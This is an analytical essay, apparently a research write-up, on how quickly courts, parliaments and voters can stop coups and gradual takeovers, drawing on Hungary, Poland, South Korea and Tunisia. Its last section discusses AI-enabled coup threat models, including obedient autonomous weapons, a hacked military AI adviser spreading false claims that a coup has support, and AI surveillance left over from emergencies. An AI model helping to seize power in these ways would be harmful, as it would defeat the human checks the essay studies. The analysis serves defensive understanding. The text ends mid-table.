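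A threat can only deter leaders who believe it applies to them. ECOWAS's strikes in Benin gave the region's officers a reason to fear a response within hours, but a president who plans to close parliament has less reason to fear one, because Tunisia's president did so without facing a similarly fast response. An assessor should therefore find out who could cut off the government's money if the president, rather than the army, broke the constitution, and whether that decision would need the vote of the president or his allies.

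## Elections and the reversal of gradual takeovers

If courts, parliament and other governments all fail to stop a leader, voters may still do so at the next election. Elections are deliberately held years apart because a government needs time to carry out its policies before voters can judge them. Fixed dates also stop a leader from calling an election when the opposition is weakest.

The governing parties in Hungary and Poland both began their takeovers within months of winning, so voters had to wait almost a full four-year term for their first chance to respond. If a takeover began at a random point in the term, the average wait would be two years.

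An election can still reverse a gradual takeover if the opposition can win it and take office. The last such election may come years after the courts lose their independence, and voters can get several chances. Hungarians re-elected Viktor Orbán three times after his 2010 victory before voting him out in 2026.

### How long democratic decline lasts

In *Disruption or Erosion?*, Walz, a political scientist at the University of Mainz, examined 94 episodes since 1900 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. Of these, 69 (73%) lasted five years or less.

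Walz tried dividing lines from one to ten years, looking for two groups whose members declined at similar rates. None worked well, but five years worked best. He explains this by the usual electoral term, which is slightly shorter than five years. Leaders who want to escape the voters can either change the rules abruptly, before a free election can remove them, or move slowly enough that the opposition finds it hard to point to a clear threat.

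This is plausible, but it is an assumption about how leaders think. A stronger test would compare the timing of each takeover with the date of that country's next election, since term lengths differ between countries.

More than half of the fast declines that ended in a change of regime have happened since 1989, while slow declines have become more common. A country therefore needs some checks that work within days and others that can survive for a decade.

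Of the finished episodes, 64 of 66 fast ones and 11 of 15 slow ones ended in a change of regime. These counts are approximate, because they total two more finished episodes than Walz reports elsewhere. A slow decline still seems to leave more chance of rescue, although several slow episodes were unfinished and could yet end in a change of regime. Episode length measures how long a country's democracy ratings kept falling. This may be longer than the seizure time, because a leader may become impossible to remove before the ratings stop falling.

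### How often democracies recover

Walz's data come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions. Nord and Lindberg (2025), also using V-Dem data, count 99 episodes of autocratization (a substantial and sustained decline in democratic institutions) that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023.

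They found that 46% of these episodes ended in a U-turn, in which democracy broke down but the decline then stopped and democratization soon resumed. On average, the reversal came within five years of the start of the decline. In another 11%, democracy never broke down. These percentages seem to exclude 15 recent episodes whose outcome was still unknown, since 39 and 9 of the other 84 episodes are 46% and 11%. In the remaining 36 episodes, or 43%, democracy broke down without a prompt recovery.

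The five-year average covers only countries that recovered, so it is not a forecast for a country whose democracy has just begun to decline. The definition also excludes late recoveries. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) does not count Ghana's democratization in 1992 as a reversal of the December 1981 coup, because the military government had ruled for a decade and reshaped the country's institutions.

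An election can reverse a gradual takeover even after democracy has broken down, as happened in Zambia. President Michael Sata took office in 2011, and his party restricted free speech and assembly. His successor, Edgar Lungu, seemed secure by 2021 but lost that year's election to Hakainde Hichilema, whose supporters had organized largely out of sight.

According to Nord and Lindberg, in democracies that avoided breakdown, voters usually removed the leader in an election. They add that attempts to remove an incumbent by irregular means are the most likely to end in breakdown. This gives an opposition a reason to wait for the vote, although some oppositions may turn to irregular means only because the next election already looks hopeless.

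### The dispute over expert ratings

Even researchers using V-Dem data have reached different totals. In *Deterring Dictatorship*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2020) counted 96 episodes in democracies up to 2019 and found that 19 of those democracies avoided breakdown. Nord and Lindberg count only nine that did, although their data run four years longer. The differences probably come from revised ratings and definitions.

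In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised a more basic objection, that the experts might have become more pessimistic in their ratings. They examined facts that need little judgment, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. V-Dem researchers replied that subtler damage doesn't show up in such facts, and that they saw little evidence of growing pessimism among their experts.

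This dispute affects gradual takeovers more than coups, because recognizing that soldiers have closed parliament doesn't require expert judgment. Experts may also rate a country more generously once the opposition has won, which would make elections look more effective at restoring democracy than they are.

### Which checks weaken first

*Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) compared 31 indicators of democracy in pairs to see which usually declined first. Courts and legislatures tended to weaken first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. But Nord and Lindberg say that leaders typically attack the media and civil society first. The order may depend on the country, since Sato and colleagues found that the media and civil society weakened earlier in countries with more experience of democracy.

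A fairly run election is poor evidence that a country is safe from a gradual takeover. By the time a leader interferes with the vote, the judges who would hear a complaint may be loyal to the government, and the journalists who would report the interference may have lost their jobs. An assessor should therefore set earlier deadlines for the courts and the media than for the election.

Sato and colleagues also found that democracy typically broke down when the decline began with weaker oversight of the executive, a legislature less able to investigate, or less autonomy for the body that runs elections. This doesn't prove that these losses are worse than others, because most episodes end in breakdown whatever comes first. Losing an independent electoral body is still an urgent warning, because it directly threatens elections, the check that usually lasts longest.

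### Hungary, 2010–2026

| Date | Time elapsed | Step |
|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | 0 | Orbán's party, Fidesz, wins two-thirds of the seats |
| July 2010 | 3 months | Parliament lets the governing party nominate constitutional judges without opposition support |
| November 2010 | 7 months | Parliament limits the Constitutional Court's power over budget and tax laws |
| December 2011 | 1 year 8 months | Parliament passes a new election law |
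| January 2012 | 1 year 8 months | A new constitution takes effect |
| April 2014 | 4 years | Fidesz wins two-thirds of the seats again |
| April 2026 | 16 years | The opposition party Tisza wins a landslide |
| July 2026 | 16 years 3 months | Parliament votes to remove President Tamás Sulyok |

Orbán had the votes to amend the constitution, so he could make each of these changes legally. Voters could first respond in the 2014 election. By then, his government had redrawn the districts, abolished the second round of voting and cut parliament from 386 seats to 199. Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with about 45% of the vote. International observers said it had an undue advantage, partly because of biased media coverage.

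Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds majorities again in 2018 and 2022. Neither the European Union's Article 7 procedure nor Hungary's parliament, which had granted Orbán open-ended emergency powers in 2020, stopped him during those years. But the opposition could still campaign, and officials still counted its votes. The election system favored whichever party came first, so it helped Péter Magyar's Tisza party when Tisza came first in 2026.

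The response time was therefore almost 16 years, counting from July 2010. An observer in 2022 could reasonably have thought that Orbán had consolidated power, since no court or parliament could remove him and he had just won his fourth election in a row. By the definition used for other countries, he never had, because a domestic institution did remove him, although people lost jobs or fair trials in the meantime.

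Magyar moved much faster than the voters had. On July 13, three months after the election, parliament voted 139 to six for a constitutional amendment to remove Sulyok, while Fidesz boycotted the session. In *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, Spike (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Sulyok had five days to sign the amendment and that Tisza had promised to impeach him if he refused. The amendment also changed the judicial system, created an office to investigate financial abuses under Orbán, and limited lawmakers to 12 years in office.

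### Poland, 2015–2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | The outgoing parliament elects five judges, and Law and Justice (PiS) wins the election |
| December 2015 | The new parliament elects five other judges, and President Andrzej Duda swears them in |
| December 2016 | Julia Przyłębska, whom PiS had nominated as a judge, becomes president of the Constitutional Tribunal |
| October 2019 | PiS wins a second term |
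| October 2023 | PiS loses its majority |
| March 2026 | The new majority begins filling vacancies on the tribunal |
| October 30, 2026 | One of the new judges announces the suspension of the tribunal's president |

Both sides helped start the dispute. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, recounts that the outgoing government, led by the Civic Platform party, rushed through five appointments in its last weeks. The tribunal ruled that three of the five were lawful, so only two of the judges PiS had chosen could keep their seats. PiS rejected the ruling and installed all five of its judges. It gained control of the 15-member tribunal over about a year, as more seats fell vacant.

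Voters had their first chance to respond in 2019 and re-elected PiS. They removed it from power in 2023, almost eight years after its first move against the tribunal, but the election did not restore the court's independence. Prime Minister Donald Tusk's coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto. President Duda stayed in office until 2025, when Poles elected another president aligned with PiS, Karol Nawrocki.

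Tusk's government ignored the tribunal's rulings and, until March 2026, refused to fill its vacancies. Parliament then began electing judges, and in September it elected Maciej Berek, a close associate of Tusk. Nawrocki refused to swear in the new judges, so they took their oaths in parliament.

On October 30 the new judges entered the tribunal while riot police guarded it. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, announced that she had suspended the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski. His supporters cut through the fence with a power tool, but police kept him out, according to Notes from Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026). Nawrocki was flying to Senegal and had his plane turn back.

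At about 1 a.m. on October 31, Polish president Nawrocki pushed past Korwin-Piotrowska to enter the building. Notes from Poland's *Polish president in physical confrontation with judges amid power struggle* (2026) reports that a presidential aide accused two of the judges of violating the inviolability of the head of state, while Berek said Nawrocki had barged into Korwin-Piotrowska "with great force". Nawrocki then called political leaders to talks.

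The confrontation settled little, and eleven years after the takeover began, Poles still could not agree on who led the Constitutional Tribunal. In mid-November the Supreme Court rejected the government's position on the tribunal (Notes from Poland, *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal*, 2026), but many Supreme Court judges owe their posts to PiS's changes to the judiciary. Later that month the tribunal announced a 12-month suspension of its chief justice (Notes from Poland, *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice*, 2026).

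### Whether rapid restoration is lawful

Defenders of the Polish judges argue that parliament, not the president, chooses members of the tribunal. *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls the new judges duly elected and the oath largely ceremonial. If a president could keep judges out by refusing to hear their oaths, he would have a veto over parliament's choices. The tribunal ruled in December 2015 that the president must promptly swear in properly elected judges. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the tribunal was no longer impartial after PiS's appointments.

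Święczkowski and PiS call the suspension a coup. It does not fit the definition used for other countries, because nobody tried to unseat the executive, but it could still be unlawful. Even if parliament properly elected Korwin-Piotrowska, she may not have had the power to suspend the tribunal's president. She relied on her seniority and accused him of irregularities. Maciej Nowicki of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, who thinks a complete reset of the tribunal could be necessary, called the legal basis doubtful and criticized the police presence, according to ABC News' *What to know about the crisis around Poland's Constitutional Tribunal* (2026).

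Nowicki suggested appointing an entirely new bench under revised rules, which would be easier to defend but would probably need Nawrocki's cooperation. Tusk says only decisive action can restore the rule of law. PiS hopes to return to power in next year's election, so waiting could mean losing the chance to act. Szczerbiak warns of the opposite danger, a lasting "legal dualism" in which people accept a judge's authority only if they support the same political side.

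The procedure was clearer in Hungary, where Tisza had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. Magyar said voters had given him a mandate to remove President Sulyok, whom he accused of failing to resist Orbán's antidemocratic steps. Fidesz called the amendment to remove Sulyok an unprecedented assault on democracy. Sulyok refused to resign and argued that the amendment was unconstitutional, according to Euronews' *Can Hungary's PM Magyar really remove President Sulyok from office?* (2026).

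A valid procedure does not fully answer Sulyok's objection, because Orbán had also used one. Orbán's new constitution ended the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, more than three years early. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had violated Baka's rights. The ruling does not decide Sulyok's case, because he is a head of state and not a judge, but it shows why a two-thirds vote to remove one named person is a poor precedent.

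One way to tell restoration from a new takeover is to ask whether the new rules also restrict the people who wrote them. A 12-year limit on lawmakers would eventually apply to Tisza's members too, although it would affect Fidesz more if earlier years in parliament counted. Removing a president does not restrict the new majority, which can elect the next one.

### Elections called by the person seizing power

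A leader can also use an election to complete a seizure of power. On December 2, 1851, President Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte of France dissolved the National Assembly and had leading opponents arrested. Less than three weeks later, he held a referendum on his rule and officially won about 92% of the vote. Hitler in March 1933 and Fujimori in November 1992 also held elections after they had begun removing the limits on their power.

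Election results can still surprise the leader. In December 1993, 82 days after Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament, a nationalist opposition party won the largest share of the party-list vote for a new one. But on the same day, voters approved a constitution that greatly strengthened the president and weakened the parliament in which his opponents had won seats.

Indira Gandhi of India lost power in an election she called herself. In January 1977, during the emergency, she announced a vote for March and released most of the jailed opposition leaders. She lost her majority and her own seat, and a new government took office in March.

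If a leader calls a vote soon after a seizure, an assessor should check whether opponents are free, who will count the ballots and what would happen if the leader lost. In India, Indira Gandhi's defeat in 1977 put another party in power. French voters could reject Bonaparte's proposal in 1851, but he had already closed the assembly that might have replaced him.

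## Whether speed decides the outcome

Hungary's voters took almost 16 years to remove Viktor Orbán, while Russia's Constitutional Court ruled against Boris Yeltsin within hours but failed to stop him. Some institutions that failed might have lost even if they had acted faster, because soldiers and officials had already decided whom to obey.

### Two theories of coups

Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968) makes the classic case for speed. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) summarizes Luttwak as treating a coup much like a battle, which the more competent side wins through secrecy, speed and tactical skill. The plotters have to finish before their opponents can organize. *How to Seize a Country*, Time's review of the book, puts the average length of a coup at about 13 hours from its physical launch. If Luttwak is right, only institutions that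 can act overnight have much chance against a coup, and almost any delay to the coup helps those institutions.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Both sides belong to the same army and want to govern the country, not ruin it in a civil war, so most officers avoid fighting and join the side they expect to win. Singh therefore argues that coups are not much like battles. He also rejects the idea that they resemble elections, with officers backing whichever side they prefer.

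Singh's theory explains how a small faction can win. For example, Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of coups that use AI, says in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a tenth of the army might take power even if most of the rest prefer the existing government. Each officer sees no one else resisting and concludes that the others support the coup, so nobody resists.

Luttwak thinks speed makes a coup succeed, whereas Singh thinks the expectation of success makes it both fast and successful. Singh says in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that stronger coup makers have a more "quick, orderly" coup. If Singh is right, a quick success may show only that everyone expected it. Both theories predict that fast attempts succeed more often than slow ones, so finding that pattern would not tell us which is right. The failed coups in Germany in 1920, Spain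 in 1981 and the Soviet Union in 1991 all lasted longer than 13 hours, as either theory would predict.

The theories differ more in their advice to defenders. Luttwak considers an hour gained by blocking a road useful in itself, while Singh considers it useful mainly if soldiers learn something in that hour that changes whom they expect to win. Singh credits King Juan Carlos's television broadcast with defeating the Spanish coup of 1981.

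### How good Singh's evidence is

Singh analyzed 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and conducted hundreds of hours of interviews, mostly about seven attempts in Ghana. Most of the officers said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They cited their own interests and their duty not to waste their soldiers' lives. These accounts are recollections, and an officer who chose the losing side has reasons to play down his convictions.

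The Soviet coup is a harder case for Luttwak. According to Singh, the plotters had much more force than Yeltsin, but his side convinced the public and the army that the plotters' troops were deserting. The plotters began to doubt that their soldiers would obey and cancelled the assault on the Russian parliament.

Coups by senior officers also succeed more often in Singh's statistics. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar difference in 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for other officers, who mostly came from the middle and lower ranks. Albrecht and colleagues see this as support for Singh, because a chief of staff can more easily make a coup look as if it has already succeeded than a captain can.

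Sutton (2016) objects in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, that higher rank may simply bring more military power. This is possible because a chief of staff can give orders to more units. But majors and colonels directly command the fighting units, so a theory based on force alone would not obviously predict that these officers lose so often.

A revolt in Japan in February 1936 failed despite its speed. More than a thousand soldiers under junior officers killed several leaders and occupied large parts of central Tokyo. In the first few hours, their sympathizers in the army's leadership were in the stronger position, and some undecided officers considered joining. Then the emperor, whom soldiers regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down. Doing so took three days only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital. Orbach argues from this that ideology and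 civilians mattered more than Singh allows. Singh could reply that every officer knew from the emperor's order which side would win.

The Turkish plotters of 2016 captured a television station and broadcast a statement, but President Erdoğan reached the public by video call. Singh says the statement lacked credibility because a newscaster read it and no leader put his name to it. That may be true, but his theory becomes hard to test if a flawed statement can explain any failed broadcast. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* makes a similar objection to his account of a 1967 attempt in Ghana. Singh thinks the attempt nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled information, yet loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

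In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) found that coups were less likely to succeed against governments that had set up other security forces to balance the army. This was mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist, rather than because the plotters found it harder to coordinate. Soldiers who would lose their jobs or their unit under the new rulers may fight even if they expect to be defeated.

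### Defection in self-coups

Chin and Wright, in an article republished by Asia Times, say that most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect. They add that large protests can make soldiers nervous enough to defect. Singh, however, doubts that street protests can stop a coup that is otherwise succeeding.

The Korea Times reported that soldiers sent to seize the servers of South Korea's election commission stalled, some by eating instant noodles at a nearby shop. A superior had allegedly beaten one major who objected and forced him onto a bus. The soldiers were still stalling when the National Assembly voted to end martial law, and they left without the servers. They believed the orders were illegal, which suggests that their convictions mattered, but Singh would also expect soldiers to stall when they don't yet know who will win.

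Analysts disagree about whether the Assembly's speed or the soldiers' reluctance ended martial law in South Korea. 38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* (2025) emphasizes that the Assembly convened before troops could block it, although the unity of the armed forces usually decides such contests. *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration* suggests that only the military's self-restraint stopped Yoon. Both could be right, because the soldiers' hesitation gave members time to vote. Speed mattered that night because many of the people whose obedience Yoon needed were still undecided.

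### What the records leave out

Leaders choose when to try to seize power, so success rates are a poor guide to how strong institutions are. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk. If so, the success rate mostly reflects the odds they were willing to accept.

In a simple version of this argument, plotters gain *B* if they succeed, lose *C* if they fail, and succeed with probability *p*. They act once *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently once *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If they would lose as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding, they act when their chance reaches one half, which is close to the actual success rate of coups. A sitting president has more to lose. If he would lose four times as much by failing as he would gain by succeeding, he waits for an 80% chance. The high success rate of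 self-coups could therefore partly reflect caution among presidents, not just weak institutions.

Better institutions might reduce the number of successful self-coups without lowering the success rate. Suppose ten presidents attempt self-coups and eight succeed. After a reform, only five try and four succeed. The reform has halved the number of successful self-coups, but the success rate is still 80%.

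Real plotters do not calculate this well, though. De Bruin found that balancing the army with other forces made coups less likely to succeed but was not associated with fewer attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt the following year, perhaps because some officers wanted to act before the force was ready.

Researchers also miss some of the attempts that do happen, and leaving out failed ones makes seizures look more successful than they are. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015*, are confident that they have found all the successful coups. They describe their coverage of failed attempts as good and their coverage of plots as more questionable.

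The best-known cases can make self-coups seem more likely to fail than they are. Investigators could reconstruct Yoon's attempt of December 3, 2024, almost minute by minute because it failed, while a leader who succeeds can usually control the courts and archives. Chin and Wright also count self-coups in South Korea by Park Chung-hee in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan in 1980, both of which succeeded.

Data on response times also have a gap, because an institution that a leader has abolished cannot respond. In eight disputes, from Truman's seizure of the steel mills to Yoon's removal, the median time from the act to the final court ruling was about 43 days. Peru's constitutional tribunal in 1992 and Tunisia's missing constitutional court in 2021 issued no ruling, so that figure excludes them. Counting both as slower than the other eight raises the median to 53 days. An assessor should record such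 courts as not responding instead of leaving them out.

### An illustration with fixed and shortenable time

If both sides work faster, they can shorten some steps, such as drafting a decree or a ruling, but not others, such as a flight or a waiting period set by law. The numbers here are only an illustration.

A seizure takes 50 days, 5 of them fixed. The response takes 30 days, 10 of them fixed. The institution therefore acts 20 days before the seizure is complete. Now let everything except the fixed parts become ten times faster on both sides:

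- Seizure: 5 + 45/10 = 9.5 days
- Response: 10 + 20/10 = 12 days

The institution is now two and a half days late, although both sides sped up equally. If both sides speed up by a factor of *k* instead of ten, the institution's margin is 25/*k* − 5 days, which reaches zero when *k* is 5 and both sides take 14 days.

Different fixed parts give different results. Each row of the table applies the same tenfold speed-up.

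| Example | Seizure, before and after | Response, before and after | In time afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 days (5 fixed), 9.5 | 30 days (10 fixed), 12 | No |
| Response has a shorter fixed part | 50 days (5 fixed), 9.5 | 30 days (5 fixed), 7.5 | Yes |
| Seizure has a longer fixed part | 50 days (10 fixed), 14 | 30 days (10 fixed), 12 | Yes |
| Response is slower but mostly shortenable | 50 days (5 fixed), 9.5 | 60 days (2 fixed), 7.8 | Yes |

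Speeding up both sides equally can make an institution late only if it would otherwise have been in time and its fixed part is longer than the seizure's. The last row shows the opposite case, in which an institution that would have been ten days late responds in time. With the original seizure and a 30-day response, the institution can have up to about seven fixed days and still respond in time.

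The calculation treats the two times as independent, but in Singh's theory they affect each other. A court that announces an early hearing may make officers hesitate, which slows the seizure before the judges have decided anything. Lawmakers can also shorten a "fixed" waiting period in advance.

### The same split in South Korea and Tunisia

South Korean soldiers entered the Assembly's main building 117 minutes after Yoon declared martial law. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, the helicopter crews began preparing for takeoff about 20 minutes after the declaration, then waited 12 minutes for clearance to enter Seoul's airspace. Those 32 minutes could have been shortened. If they had been cut to a tenth and the other 85 had stayed the same, the soldiers would have entered after about 88 minutes.

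The Assembly voted after 155 minutes. Members spent roughly the first 93 minutes travelling to parliament, a fixed delay as long as they had to vote in person, so the result depends on the 62 minutes that followed.

| If the last 62 minutes were | Vote after | Soldiers' time inside before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| As they happened, with no speed-up | 155 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Shortenable | 99 minutes | 11 minutes |
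| Fixed | 155 minutes | 67 minutes |

Much of that hour probably could not have been shortened. Many members were still struggling to reach the chamber, and the speaker, Woo Won-shik, insisted on following correct procedure although anxious colleagues pressed him to hurry, according to Al Jazeera's *Unlikely political ‘Thor’ emerges from South Korea’s martial law crisis* (2024). Speeding up both sides equally would therefore probably have given the soldiers more time to stop the vote, if they were willing to use it.

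Yoon took another 3 hours and 25 minutes to comply. The constitutional clause quoted by The Korea Times sets no deadline for doing so. DW reported that Yoon said he would lift martial law through a cabinet meeting, so ministers had to gather. But much of the delay was up to Yoon, and the Assembly could not have shortened it by working faster.

Saied took 59 days to issue his decree on lawmaking in Tunisia. Almost none of that delay seems to have been necessary, since Fujimori issued a similar decree within two days. Tunisia never set up its constitutional court. Under the constitution, anyone seeking a ruling from it would have had to wait 30 days before asking, but the judges could have answered in less than the 15 days they were allowed.

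On paper, the court would have ruled on day 45, two weeks before Saied's decree. Speeding up both sides equally by only about one and a half times would have erased that lead, with both finishing around day 40. At ten times the speed, Saied would have finished on day 6 and the court between days 31 and 32.

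## How AI could shorten a seizure

A leader who wants to seize power has to wait while people draft decrees, choose names and decide whether to help. AI could remove some of that waiting, but it could not bring forward an election or the end of a judge's term. The table gives an example of each stage without AI.

| Stage | Example without AI | What AI might speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Yoon planned martial law for about nine months | Legal research and choosing names |
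| Winning cooperation | Hitler gained the army's oath 18 months after taking office | Recruitment, if machines can replace people who might refuse |
| Issuing orders | Fujimori gave himself lawmaking power within two days | Writing decrees and instructing every office |
| Enforcement | Turkey dismissed 100,000 public employees in five months | Searching records and finding people |
| Suppressing opposition | A general strike helped defeat Kapp in about four days | Surveillance, propaganda and replacing strikers |

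In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in detail that AI would help someone carry out a coup if it surpassed the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. In April 2025 they thought AI was still too limited to help much. Models have improved a great deal since, so that judgment may no longer hold for planning or hacking, but no army has replaced its soldiers with machines.

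### Preparation

A leader planning a seizure needs to know which officials would resist and which legal powers could justify each step. Working this out normally takes a staff, and any member might reveal the plan. Forethought argues that a leader with exclusive access to advanced AI could out-plan everyone else, since one system might do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. Opponents with equally good AI could look for the gaps in the law that the leader would use and try to close them, so the leader's advantage depends on denying them such AI.

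Davidson told AXRP in 2025 that it was much less clear whether exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI systems in the army or the government. He also expected AI to master political strategy later than coding or mathematics, where a computer can check answers during training.

The seizure time does not include preparation, but faster preparation would leave less warning. In Turkey, the years spent gathering names before the 2016 purge left some visible signs. A leader whose AI could sort bank and phone records in a week could put off gathering names until just before he acted. He would still need the records, so rules on who may combine government databases become more important as analysis gets easier.

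Forethought also describes a leader or a company secretly building a robot army in automated factories. Raising an armed force today takes many people and a long time, so others would notice. Davidson accepts that this route depends on "more sci-fi-esque" claims about what superintelligent AI could do.

### Winning cooperation

AI's largest effect could be to reduce a leader's dependence on soldiers, officials and workers, whom even dictators need. According to Davidson, a leader must usually offer supporters an ideology or justification to rally behind, which limits how openly he can grab power. If AI systems loyal to him could do his supporters' jobs, he would not have to recruit these people or risk their defection.

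Forethought's main example is an army of autonomous weapons. A government under pressure from a foreign rival might train these weapons to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The weapons might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would refuse. Davidson thinks a leader might need to control only a tenth of them, provided the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

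*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will decide to replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper machines, because not doing so may look irresponsible. It asks whether AI systems controlling dangerous weapons could allow the kind of human disobedience that mattered in the history of nuclear weapons. It also suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep their forces under human control.

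Some people's roles could be automated with much less advanced technology than others. Software that automatically cleared military flights could have saved Yoon's helicopters the 12 minutes they spent waiting to enter Seoul's airspace. But the soldiers who held back inside the Assembly probably helped its members more than the delay did, and replacing those soldiers would take robots that can force their way through a barricaded corridor.

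*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, because an AI system has none of the feelings that make people obey or fear punishment. It argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because the systems could turn against the regime and automation will leave many citizens redundant and resentful.

This is a better argument against lasting rule by AI than against a quick seizure. Davidson points out that a leader who wrongly believed his systems were loyal could still use them to take power and lose control of them later. A leader who understood the danger might not try. Making all the systems obey one person could also be very hard, since Davidson expects an automated army to contain hundreds of different ones.

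### Acting before a court can

Officials often delay, misread or quietly ignore a president's orders. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argues that AI could end this. He imagines a model, trained on a president's speeches and orders, that checks every government memo against the president's likely wishes. The president could then in effect have an opinion on every permit and regulation, and officials would find it harder to stall by claiming not to know what the president wanted.

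Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* says that AI systems could act together so quickly that courts would have no chance to stop an unlawful action. People would have to seek a remedy afterward, which is harder to get against the federal government and may come too late to help.

How much AI's speed matters depends on the action. In March 2025, planes carrying Venezuelans to El Salvador were still in the air when a judge told the government to turn them around. AI might have chosen the passengers and prepared the paperwork sooner, but it could not have made the flight much shorter. Other actions, such as canceling a visa, freezing a bank account or cutting off a grant, can take effect almost instantly, so a court would have to act before the decision or undo it later.

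### An emergency that passes in 48 hours

Rozenshtein also describes an emergency in which a foreign adversary uses AI to attack power grids, banks or water plants. Within hours, the president invokes emergency laws, and the government uses AI to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis may pass in 48 hours, but the surveillance continues and expands with the next emergency.

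In this scenario, the president finishes before Congress can react, the details are secret, and judges defer to claims of national security. The government's own AI might even decide what counts as a threat.

The ratification windows in India, the Philippines and South Africa would still be open when such a crisis ended, so a leader could let the declaration lapse without facing a vote. A sunset clause would end the emergency powers, but the monitoring systems and their data could remain unless the law set an expiry date for them too.

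The prediction about judges is less certain. In an October 2025 talk, Rozenshtein mentioned President Trump's tariffs as a use of emergency powers. Four months later the Supreme Court struck down those tariffs, so judges don't always defer, even if they are slow.

Surveillance left over from an emergency would save time for a leader who later seized power. The leader would inherit a system for finding opponents, just as the Nazis inherited police files on Communists. The surveillance alone is not a seizure of power, since parliament and the courts can still function.

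### Enforcement and opposition

Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Forethought argues that cheap AI labor would let a leader do so, or use these powers selectively against opponents. Rozenshtein gives the example of a system that finds every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts a case against each. Legislators often set harsh penalties expecting officials to pursue only the serious cases, so enforcing every rule could punish people more severely than the legislators intended.

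Rozenshtein accepts that such a system might also be fairer, because it could treat identical violations the same way. The system would still need officers to make arrests and somewhere to hold people. AI would therefore save more time on a mass dismissal, which needs only a list and a signature, than on mass detention.

AI could also weaken protests and strikes. Rozenshtein imagines a president who responds to a scandal by flooding social media with messages written for each reader. In another of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses and make it tell every user that a coup already has broad support. If Naunihal Singh is right that officers join the side they expect to win, this message could speed up the coup and help it succeed. The hack would work much less well if units relied on different advisers or telephoned each other.

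Strikers are harder to overcome. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society opposed it. He thinks advanced AI might let such a government replace the people who would not cooperate. But the workers who shut off Berlin's power and water in 1920 did physical jobs, so software alone could not have replaced them all.

### What US agencies report

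These scenarios are projections. The best public record of how a government actually uses AI is the inventories that US agencies must publish. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Nearly 60% of the uses with a reported stage of development were still in a pilot or an earlier stage.

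Better reporting explains some of the growth. NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began listing research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The totals also leave out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, where AI would matter most to a coup. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Justice Department withheld some information and that the FBI's listed uses rose from 19 to 50.

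US federal agencies labeled 445 uses of AI "high-impact", including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 114 at the Justice Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The label applies when AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety, as Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains. The label triggers extra safeguards, but an agency can avoid them by deciding that the AI only supports a human decision.

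The Department of Homeland Security gives its reasons for three immigration enforcement tools in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, *Mobile Fortify* and *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. ICE is the agency that carries out deportations.

| Tool | What it does | Stated reason | High-impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELITE | Extracts addresses from records such as warrants | Officers spend too long reading messy records | No, after review |
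| Mobile Fortify | Matches faces and fingerprints to government records | Officers need to identify people in the field | Yes |
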